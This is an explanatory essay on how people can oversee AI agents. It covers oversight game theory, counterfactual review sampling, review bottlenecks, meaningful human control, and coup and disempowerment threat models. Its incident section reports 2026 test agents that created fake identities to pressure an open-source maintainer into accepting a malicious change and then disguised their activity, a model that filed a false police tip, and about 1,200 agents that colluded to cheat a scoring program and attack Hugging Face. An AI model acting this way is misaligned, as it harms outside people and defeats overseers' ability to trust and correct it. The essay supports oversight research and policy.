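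If she could see the code type as well, she would make every decision correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whichever side knows everything the other knows can safely make all the decisions. They also prove that an assistant can always defer to the person if it can tell her everything it has observed, though in practice she would also have to understand what it told her.

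Telling her only a little more can have the opposite effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when she knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, the best policy has the assistant run one type of code without asking. The average result improves, but the assistant asks her less often. Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are outside their examples. They also caution that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what people care about, so people shouldn't always want the policy with the best average payoff.

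### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, studied how an agent and its human overseer could learn to share work. At each step, the agent either acts alone ("play") or asks, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee. She can change the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. The game represents agents that work too quickly for anyone to interrupt, so she has no veto when the agent acts alone.

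Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone instead of asking a person can't make that person worse off. Their incentives must rise and fall together, in a sense the paper defines, and the person must get no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same score, which falls with each unsafe action, each question and each check. The guarantee then follows almost by definition, and the difficult part is writing a score that covers every unsafe action. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as a specification for designers to meet, and also prove a weaker guarantee for incentives that differ slightly.

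In a simulated test of the shared score, an agent's usual route to its goal had filled with lava. The overseer could recognise danger but knew nothing about the goal, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent learned to ask the overseer at about 28% of steps, and the pair reached the goal without touching the lava. An overseer who can recognise danger may therefore be useful without being good at the task.

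A more realistic experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant received incomplete instructions, such as a request to place a first cryptocurrency trade without saying how much or whether to buy or sell. On scenarios held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. But the "human" was also a language model, which oversaw 99.8% of risky steps without the inattention that real people show. The risks were labelled in advance, and a check at a risky step always prevented the harm. The experiment shows that an agent can learn when to ask if someone has already defined what is risky, but it doesn't show how the agent would learn with an overseer who misses things.

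*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that both players in this game have full information. It studies a version in which only the person knows what she values and only the AI knows how reliable its proposals are. This is closer to the situation of a coding agent and its user, who each have to guess when the other's judgement is better.

### Acting on a predicted veto

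If asking a person is too expensive, a system could predict what they would say. Paul Christiano, whose work on training agents from human preferences helped establish RLHF, calls this counterfactual oversight. He proposed to study it because real human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves, according to the grant summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*.

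Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* sets out his procedure:

1. Each time the system needs a judgement, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads very rarely, perhaps once in 100,000 times.
2. If the coin comes up heads, the system sends the case to a person, who may answer long after the action has taken place.
3. Whatever the coin shows, the system predicts what she would say if it consulted her, and acts on that prediction.

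At this rate, a system that made ten million decisions a day would send her about 100 of them. In an eight-hour day, she could spend nearly five minutes on each, far longer than people usually spend on a permission prompt. The extra time matters because the system would then predict her considered verdicts instead of hurried ones. In the worked example, perfectly predicting the reviewer who misses 86% of bad cases would yield 5.2. If she missed only 20% when she had time to think, predicting her perfectly would yield 8.5. Christiano suggests that a group, or even a whole electorate, could also fill the role, since no decision has to wait for the answer.

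The random sample keeps the system's predictions honest. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the system decides before anyone chooses which cases to check, and can't foresee the choice. It therefore can't behave well on those cases and badly on the others, and the checked cases don't differ systematically from the rest. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats this as ordinary machine learning whose training cases are a random selection of those that arise in use.

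The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on Atari games had no such protection once its overseer left. If she had kept sampling, she would eventually have seen some of the deaths it failed to prevent.

However, "eventually" can be a long time. If a person sees a random 1% of cases, a system will make a given kind of mistake 100 times on average by the time she sees one, unless someone notices it another way. At Christiano's rate of one case in 100,000, the average is 100,000 times.

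### When one mistake is too many

Christiano discusses this limit in *low stakes alignment*. Sampling and retraining are enough when any small group of decisions matters little. The damage a system could do before developers can retrain it on new cases is about the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions it makes in that time. If an agent that handles refunds can waste at most $50 at a time and makes 2,000 decisions between updates, the damage before a correction can't exceed $100,000. A large retailer could accept that risk, but not the risk from an agent able to delete its customer records, because retraining would come after the loss. Christiano adds that some danger remains even when stakes are low, because thousands of small changes that nobody understands can also make things worse.

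Christiano's 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Good average performance isn't enough here, and there may be no time to ask anyone, so human judgement has to come beforehand. In one approach, a second system searches for situations in which the first would do something catastrophic, a reviewer judges the simulated results, and developers train the first system on the failures. Christiano doesn't think this would work by itself, because nobody can search every possible situation and a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge.

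When there is time to ask a person, as there usually is before deleting a database, a real veto, unlike a predicted one, can stop the first mistake of a kind that the predictor has never encountered. But the system has to wait for the person every time such an action comes up, and she can review only so many.

### Sending the reviewer home

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to propose when to stop someone's payments, and an employee approves or rejects each proposal. Another model has learned to predict her decisions and currently gets every one right, so the agency replaces her with the model.

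Every claimant on today's list still gets the result she would have given, including any mistakes. In the off-switch game, her veto would now be worth nothing, because the agency could learn nothing more about today's cases by asking her.

The model can capture only some of her future changes of mind. Perhaps in March she would have met a claimant who lost his payments because the agency sent its letters to an old address, and would have become more lenient about missed deadlines. Christiano expects a good predictor to adjust to changes it knows about, so it might foresee how such a meeting would affect her. But the meeting never happens, and she gives no verdicts in April to compare with the predictions, so the agency has no way to find out whether the model is still applying the view she held in January.

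The agency also loses her ability to learn new facts. She could phone a claimant and discover that he was in hospital, even if no record mentioned it. The model's perfect score means that it has anticipated everything her calls have turned up so far, but it may not anticipate what the next one reveals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants can still choose something the person knows to be disastrous if it lacks a fact that the person has. The agency could recover some of this ability by letting the model make its own enquiries, though it would still miss anything that people would tell only another person.

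If a model that predicts an employee's decisions replaces her, she loses her authority to decide, however accurate the model is. When she refused to stop a claimant's payment, a manager who disagreed had to overrule her. The model's prediction that she would refuse protects the claimant only while managers choose to follow it. Managers who want to cut spending can change the model's settings without anyone's agreement. This is a real loss only if she had real authority before, and an employee whose managers reversed every refusal had little.

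Christiano's random sample would repair some of the damage. If the agency called her in for one case in 200, she would go on meeting claimants and making enquiries, and her new verdicts would show when the model was out of date. But the sample alone would not restore her authority, because the managers could ignore her verdicts. She would also need the right to suspend the system or to refuse changes to the model that stands in for her, neither of which would take much of her time.

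## Human speed as a brake, and the time it takes to notice a fault

The benefits employee's right to suspend the system is useful only if she learns of a fault in time to act on it. Slow human work can give her that time. It can also protect people even if she notices nothing.

Suppose a bank holds every large transfer for 24 hours so that customers can spot and cancel fraudulent ones. The bank also makes at most 100 such transfers a day, of up to $5,000 each, so thieves can take no more than $500,000 a day even if no customer is looking. The hold gives people time to notice a particular fault, and the daily limit restricts how fast the whole process can cause damage.

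A hold on a payment protects a bank customer only if she checks her account in time, the fraud is recognisable by then, and the bank can still cancel the payment. Similarly, delaying the release of an AI model helps only if someone is testing it, and each extra day of testing is less likely to reveal a fault. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, and each day of testing has a 10% chance of revealing the fault if it exists. Testers would then have a 65% chance of finding an existing fault within 10 days, 88% within 20 days and 96% within 30 days. If releasing the fault would cost 500 times as much as a day of waiting, the best choice is to test for nine days and then release the model if no fault has been found.

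A limit on speed slows the harm even when nobody has recognised the fault, but it has to cover every route. If one bank limits how fast money can leave, thieves will use a second bank if they can. The limit also only delays the harm unless somebody uses the extra time, for instance to improve the bank's fraud detection.

The pace of AI development matters most when each model helps to build the next. If people take 60 days to notice a fault and a new model takes 90 days to build, they learn of the fault before the successor is finished. If a new model takes 10 days, six successors will exist by then, each built partly by a faulty predecessor. A company can reduce that number by noticing faults sooner or by building models more slowly.

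Slowing an agent down and noticing its faults are separate protections, and a company can have one without the other. An approver who clicks "yes" out of habit slows the agent but notices nothing, while an automatic alarm can detect a fault in seconds without slowing anything.

### Three incidents in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and had seven models attempt a hacking challenge on them. It ran the challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. Agents went beyond the test in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

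In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. The maintainer, who didn't work for AISI and had no part in the test, recognised the change as malicious and refused.

Waiting for approval helps only if the reviewer uses the time better than the attacker does. In this case, the wait gave the maintainer time to examine the change, but it also gave the agent time to apply pressure. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

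AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring raised an alert about unusual data transfers on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

Staff would probably have found the malicious change much sooner than three days if they had been watching more closely, since they found it quickly once they looked. They might also have noticed that they had set up the task wrongly in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the test's limits. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when the task was set up correctly.

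The project itself was safe because its maintainer rejected the change, but one success is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch malicious code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

A less dramatic case at Anthropic took much longer to come to light. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

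Closer monitoring helps a company find a fault sooner, but the company may still take weeks to tell the people affected. In this case, a person who had to approve submissions to government websites would probably have stopped the false murder tip, because it was easy to recognise as a bad idea. Someone who read the logs the next morning would have been too late to stop it but could still have phoned the police.

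Other Anthropic evaluations show a similar delay. In July, Anthropic discovered incidents in its cybersecurity tests, the earliest from April. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. As at AISI, nearly all the delay came before anyone looked, and people acted within hours once they did.

OpenAI's case involved far more agents. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them, in separate sandboxes, communicated on an unauthorised message board. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the hacking test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheat. About 700 joined an attack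 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

The investigators worked out much of this after the attack. Greenblatt and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. The attack lasted several days, so whoever was responsible for watching the agents did not stop it early.

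Having more people watch individual agents would have been an expensive way to prevent this. If one person could follow 20 agents at once, OpenAI would have needed 60 people, and each would have seen only part of the plan. One person watching for contact between sandboxes would have had a much better chance. She would have needed to react within four hours to catch the agents before they had their cheat, but even a daily check might have cut short the attack that followed.

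OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its research systems and set clearer rules for when to escalate concerns. It also monitors the complete record of what its GPT-6 Astra model does, including the model's written reasoning. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes these changes on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The changes could help someone learn of a problem sooner, though they don't assign a person to watch every agent.

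### Keeping people in AI research

The three incidents are relevant to Narayanan's argument for having enough points of human contact across the whole process, rather than a person on every task. The OpenAI incident supports choosing those points carefully, because a person watching any one sandbox might have missed what the agents were doing together.

Suppose an AI company uses agents to propose experiments, run them, analyse the results and train the next model. Requiring a person to approve each experiment may add thousands of short delays. The company could instead require her to understand the combined results before the next training run begins, which adds one long delay but still lets her stop a fault from passing to the next model. That one review is enough only if the important faults are still recognisable by then. She could miss something that was visible only in a single experiment,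 so she would also need a way to look back at the details.

Narayanan has also argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarised his view that developers of products such as self-driving cars have to test them in real conditions, so that the products encounter failures they can learn from. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system's bugs are being fixed.

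This limit holds without a rule, but it applies more to products than to research that agents can do entirely on computers. An agent can run a coding experiment a thousand times overnight without involving customers. If a company wants people to slow that work down, it has to deliberately give them a role in it.

OpenAI has said that it will keep people in the process for now. In his statement of 9 September 2026, Lehane describes the closed loop, which he calls fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, as AI systems independently driving successive generations of more capable AI. He writes that OpenAI "should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". If the company can't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, he wants it to put safety first.

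In June, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had objected more broadly, writing that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", according to The Decoder. They expected AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, alongside human researchers. The previous autumn, OpenAI had aimed for a fully autonomous research system by that date.

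The September statement leaves a lot of room for automation. A loop where a person approves one training run every few months isn't fully autonomous, even if she understands very little of the work behind it. OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next goal, an automated researcher, as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less human input or supervision. Lehane says automated researchers will work under human supervision. Both descriptions can be true, because people can keep supervising the work but do so much less closely.

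OpenAI also largely decides, for now, what "safely" means. Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories mostly set their own rules, and he calls for governments to agree on common ways to measure progress and on standards for when development should slow or stop. Until they do, the commitment depends on OpenAI judging its own work while under pressure to release its next model.

### How far the loop has closed

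*Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* (杨), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports measurements Anthropic published in September 2026 of its own automation. By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

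By this measure, people are still involved in everything. But about 30,000 agents were working at once in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A person who spent one second on each decision, without stopping, would need over 30 years to get through them.

Anthropic relies on automatic monitoring, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, or more than 21,000 in the month and about 700 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 57 hours of work a day, which a team of eight could manage. People could therefore examine everything the monitor blocks, but only a tiny sample of what it allows. The number of blocked decisions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through, and some of those blocked may have been harmless.

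Slower development would help only if somebody used the time to make AI safer. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety work. Within AI-led research, the share was about 12%. Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since a careful argument may need hardly any, but outsiders can use these figures to check whether safety keeps a steady share as automation grows. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations verify such figures from inside the company.

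METR began work at Anthropic in August and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

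METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

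METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, that would mean the pace is 2 times the old one with AI's contribution and would be about 1.2 times without it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that progress on messier work may be different.

If the main estimate is right, human involvement has not kept development at its old speed. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, as The Decoder reports, while METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both can be true, because review may keep a project slower than agents could make it alone, as Amdahl's law predicts, yet the project can still speed up if people review less of the work or find faster ways to review it. Narayanan may be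 right that people will continue to limit the pace, but that limit gives less protection if it keeps rising.

Faster development also makes it worse to discover a fault late. If development were twice as fast, the two months before the Philadelphia tip was discovered would include about four months of progress at the earlier pace. Safety researchers can offset some of this if AI speeds up their work too, but only if they notice faults sooner as a result.

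METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it described the missing evidence where it could. It cautions that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he still considers the report well worth having.

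Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a description of what speeds up research could speed up research elsewhere and weaken any limit on pace. But withholding the description leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement for the most important finding here, that nothing obvious will slow development down.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, a view it published nearly four months later. A warning that late can still influence the next decision, but Anthropic may have been building on those models in the meantime.

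### What delay costs

People who favour slower development have to account for the benefits it delays. Lehane lists new medicines, stronger infrastructure and solutions to scientific problems among the benefits of advanced AI. If AI could bring forward a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, each month of delay would mean more than 800 deaths that the treatment could have prevented. The people who would die are harder to identify than someone harmed by a faulty model, but they matter just as much.

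This objection is stronger against limiting the pace of all AI research than against delaying a particular action. Almost nothing is lost when an agent has to wait before it contacts the police. Delaying a whole generation of models postpones every benefit that only those models can provide, though scientists could keep looking for medicines with existing ones. Nobody can know in advance how much the new models would have added, and their developers have an interest in estimating it generously.

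If one company slows down and its rivals don't, the companies least willing to wait may soon have the most capable models. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. But a company that doubts its rivals will follow has reason to slow down first only if it would lose little by doing so.

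Having time to notice a fault is valuable even when rivals don't wait. When AISI stopped its agents, it protected the people they were targeting, whatever other organisations were doing. However, a limit on the overall pace of AI progress needs most leading developers to take part, because models built elsewhere could cause the harm it was meant to postpone. A company can therefore reasonably refuse to slow its research alone, but competition is a much weaker excuse for failing to watch its own agents.

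Some dangers also develop too fast for people to handle. If an attack takes seconds, a defender who has to wait for human approval will probably respond too late. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki says that powerful, aligned AI will be necessary to "protect against rogue agents in real time". He considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

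Slow human response is a good reason to let a program stop an attack without asking, but not to let it do everything without asking. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person can then take an hour to decide whether to restart the task, because it poses no danger while it is stopped.

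Automatic shutdown works well when stopping is safe, as it usually is in a test. Shutting down a hospital's computers because of a false alarm could hurt patients, so an automatic defence there would need milder responses, such as disconnecting one account. It might also need to act before anyone understood the problem, and people would then have to review its decisions and repair any damage.

Pressure to go faster can also make human review less useful without removing it. Suppose a team can properly review 50 changes a day and its agents produce 60. The backlog grows by ten a day, and after 20 working days a new change waits four days for review. The company can run fewer agents, hire more reviewers, or let the existing reviewers spend less time on each change. The last option adds no expense at first, and it may happen without anyone deciding on it, as approval becomes a habit.

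The process would still officially include review, and each change would still need a signature. But a lack of delay can be a warning. If agents triple their output while the number of reviewers and the waiting time stay the same, reviewers must be spending less time on each change, which is a concern unless better tools have made them much faster. Bodkin and colleagues found that review comments per line fell in open-source AI projects, which may be a sign of this.

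## Does the cost of involving people protect human control?

People can keep signing off on every decision in a process long after they have stopped reading what they sign. Whether anyone still controls the process depends on what control requires, and an influential answer came from a debate about weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves should stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

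A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in a situation and the facts those reasons depend on. Correct results are not enough. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It sorted its photographs correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both understand what it can do and recognise that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements, although each group meets one. The same problem could easily arise between a company that develops a diagnostic model and a hospital that buys it.

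Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control an outcome from a distance in time and space, so they reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a person must decide shortly before every attack. They also doubt that existing military procedures are enough, since a commander may follow the procedures without understanding the weapon.

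Suppose a housing office uses software to recommend who gets which flat, and a clerk approves every recommendation. The software offers a wheelchair user a third-floor flat without a lift, because the application form never asked about disability. The clerk has a letter from her explaining the problem, but he approves the offer anyway. His approval doesn't help with tracking, because he would have approved the offer whatever the letter said. He can't explain how the software ranks applicants, and the firm that can explain it assumes he makes the decisions. The process fails both conditions even though a person approves every case.

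Suppose a flood barrier closes by itself when the sea reaches a certain height. Its engineers chose the height to protect homes while letting ships through, and they tested the barrier on simulated storms worse than any on record. An official who understands the barrier is accountable to the city for how it works. The barrier can meet both conditions even if nobody is present when it closes.

Operating the barrier is an easier task than assessing housing applications, because engineers can list nearly everything that matters about a flood and nobody can do that for housing applications. Designers can sometimes make a task easier by changing the surroundings. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists.

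They also acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack still controls it, which is why she is to blame. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army might also meet both conditions. The conditions do not settle whose reasons count, though one could object that his are not the relevant ones. Human control over AI could therefore be complete while most people have no share in it. The argument that the cost of involving people protects human control is mainly about how widely people share that control.

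### Blame without control

Putting a person into a process she can't control may do harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, though the automation had done much to confuse them.

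If a newspaper reported the wheelchair user's case, the housing office could say that the clerk had approved the offer. He might lose his job over the result, but punishing him would not improve the next recommendation.

Operators can also deserve some of the blame. The Uber employee in the Tempe crash could have braked if she had been watching the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, although the crash investigators had faulted the company too. Elish's argument fits the decision not to charge Uber better than the decision to prosecute the operator.

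In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require and, worse, that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer almost any complaint about an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, so nobody has to show that the algorithm was fit to use.

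Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. This is a high standard, and the clerks who made these decisions without software never had to meet it. Arguably, an agency should only have to show that the new process is better than the old one. But showing this would still require evidence of how the clerk and the software perform together, and a rule that only requires a clerk to be involved does not produce that evidence.

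### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act partly addresses these criticisms. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

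The fourth paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires that the people assigned to oversight be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. A plain-language summary in INNOQ's *Article 14* adds that they must be able to intervene and override the system.

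If the housing software counted as high-risk, its developer would therefore have to give the clerk the means to understand and reject a recommendation. The article does much less to ensure that he uses them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for concentrating on developers and doing too little about how design and context cause over-reliance. A clerk with 200 cases to finish by Friday will probably keep approving the recommendations, however clear the software's explanations are. Making him aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since training doesn't prevent it.

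These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and policing, the National Law Review reports. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

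Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that wanted to comply early would have to work out for itself much of what effective oversight means in practice.

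Even when Article 14 applies, it will concern the oversight of particular systems in use. It does not determine how many people an organisation needs to act, so an AI company could comply with it in every product and still do its research with ten people instead of a thousand.

### The need for many hands

The argument that this number matters has four premises:

1. Large undertakings have needed many people.
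2. Those people can refuse to take part, leak information or leave.
3. This limits what leaders and institutions can do.
4. AI labour removes the need for those people, and the limit disappears with it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies the argument to illegitimate seizures of power, which have required soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. It calls these people the "many hands" and says that "the need for cooperation acts as a natural check".

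In March 1920, troops supporting the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and drove out Germany's elected government. Much of the civil service refused to work for him, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within five days. Kapp had taken the capital with a few thousand soldiers, but he needed far more people to govern the country.

Larger plots are also harder to keep secret. If each person in a plot has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, a plot of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of exposure, while a plot of ten has a 1% chance. A leader who needs only ten people can also choose them carefully, so they are likely to be more loyal than average.

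However, people can expose or refuse only what they know about. Most of the more than 100,000 people employed by the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build the first atomic bombs. A leader can divide work into harmless-looking parts whether people or AI agents do the work.

Many people who know what they are doing cooperate anyway. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion let his men opt out before they shot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The historian Christopher Browning reports in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first. They risked little by refusing, so fear of punishment can't explain why so few did.

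This is the most serious objection to the second premise, because the need for cooperation is supposed to protect people from exactly such crimes. That need does not guarantee protection, but it may still deter some crimes, since leaders who expect refusal may never give the order, and historians have little record of orders never given. The check is probably most useful when people see an act as plainly illegitimate and expect others to refuse too, as German officials did in 1920.

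Refusing to cooperate can also protect the wrong person. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He returned within days, and most of the board members soon left. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the employees used their power against the people whose job was to oversee him. Needing people's cooperation gives them influence, and they may be mistaken or have interests of their own.

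Employees have less influence over work that others can do. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of its staff signed a protest letter and some resigned. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. The protest changed what Google did, but stopping the work would have required people elsewhere to refuse as well.

### The price of following a car

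Surveillance is a useful test of the third premise because researchers have put a dollar figure on the limit. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents would have to spend to follow a car secretly for 28 days, a period taken from the 2012 Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones*.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Multiple of the GPS cost |
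|---|---|---|
| Five cars with one agent in each | $184,800 | 770 |
| One car with two agents, who follow a radio beeper | $70,760 | 295 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | 1 |
| Phone location data from the cheapest company | $30 | 0.125 |

Human labour accounts for nearly all the difference in cost between a traditional pursuit and GPS tracking. A pursuit uses five agents and their cars for 672 hours, at a combined $275 an hour. For GPS tracking, two agents spend an hour installing the device and another hour removing it, at $50 an hour each, and there is a $40 service fee. Police could track 770 cars by GPS for the cost of one traditional pursuit.

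The estimates leave out equipment and the time it takes to examine the data. Somebody would still have to study the movements of those 770 cars, so GPS removed only part of the old limit. An AI model that could pick out the interesting journeys would remove much of the rest.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the *Jones* case that, before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police could have followed almost anyone, but only an unusually important investigation justified the expense. Bankston and Soltani want the law to step in when a practical protection like this disappears. As a rule of thumb, they propose that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. Following someone with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, so the beeper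 would pass, but GPS would not. They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary.

Critics might object that this punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is welcome, but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits to prevent abuse. Their reply is convincing about what should replace the old expense, but it does not show that the expense was a good limit in itself.

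Expense is a flawed limit on surveillance. A bill of $184,800 protects a kidnapper as well as a journalist, and it hardly restrains a government that is willing to pay. In 1989, for example, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. But nobody has to enforce a practical limit, because even an official who ignores privacy law can't send out officers he doesn't have.

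### When AI does the work

In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could let a few people seize power suddenly, without the thousands of willing soldiers and officials this once required. The head of a government or company might replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Developers might secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later adopts. Or a small group might keep the most powerful systems to itself.

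*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower loss of human control that nobody has to plot. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and customers. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did most of the work and its output funded the state, that reason would weaken, even if every official meant well and elections continued.

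The same could happen inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI research needs far fewer people, a handful of people with few checks on them could make the decisions to develop and release dangerous systems. They suggest tracking the number of human researchers at each company as one sign that this is happening.

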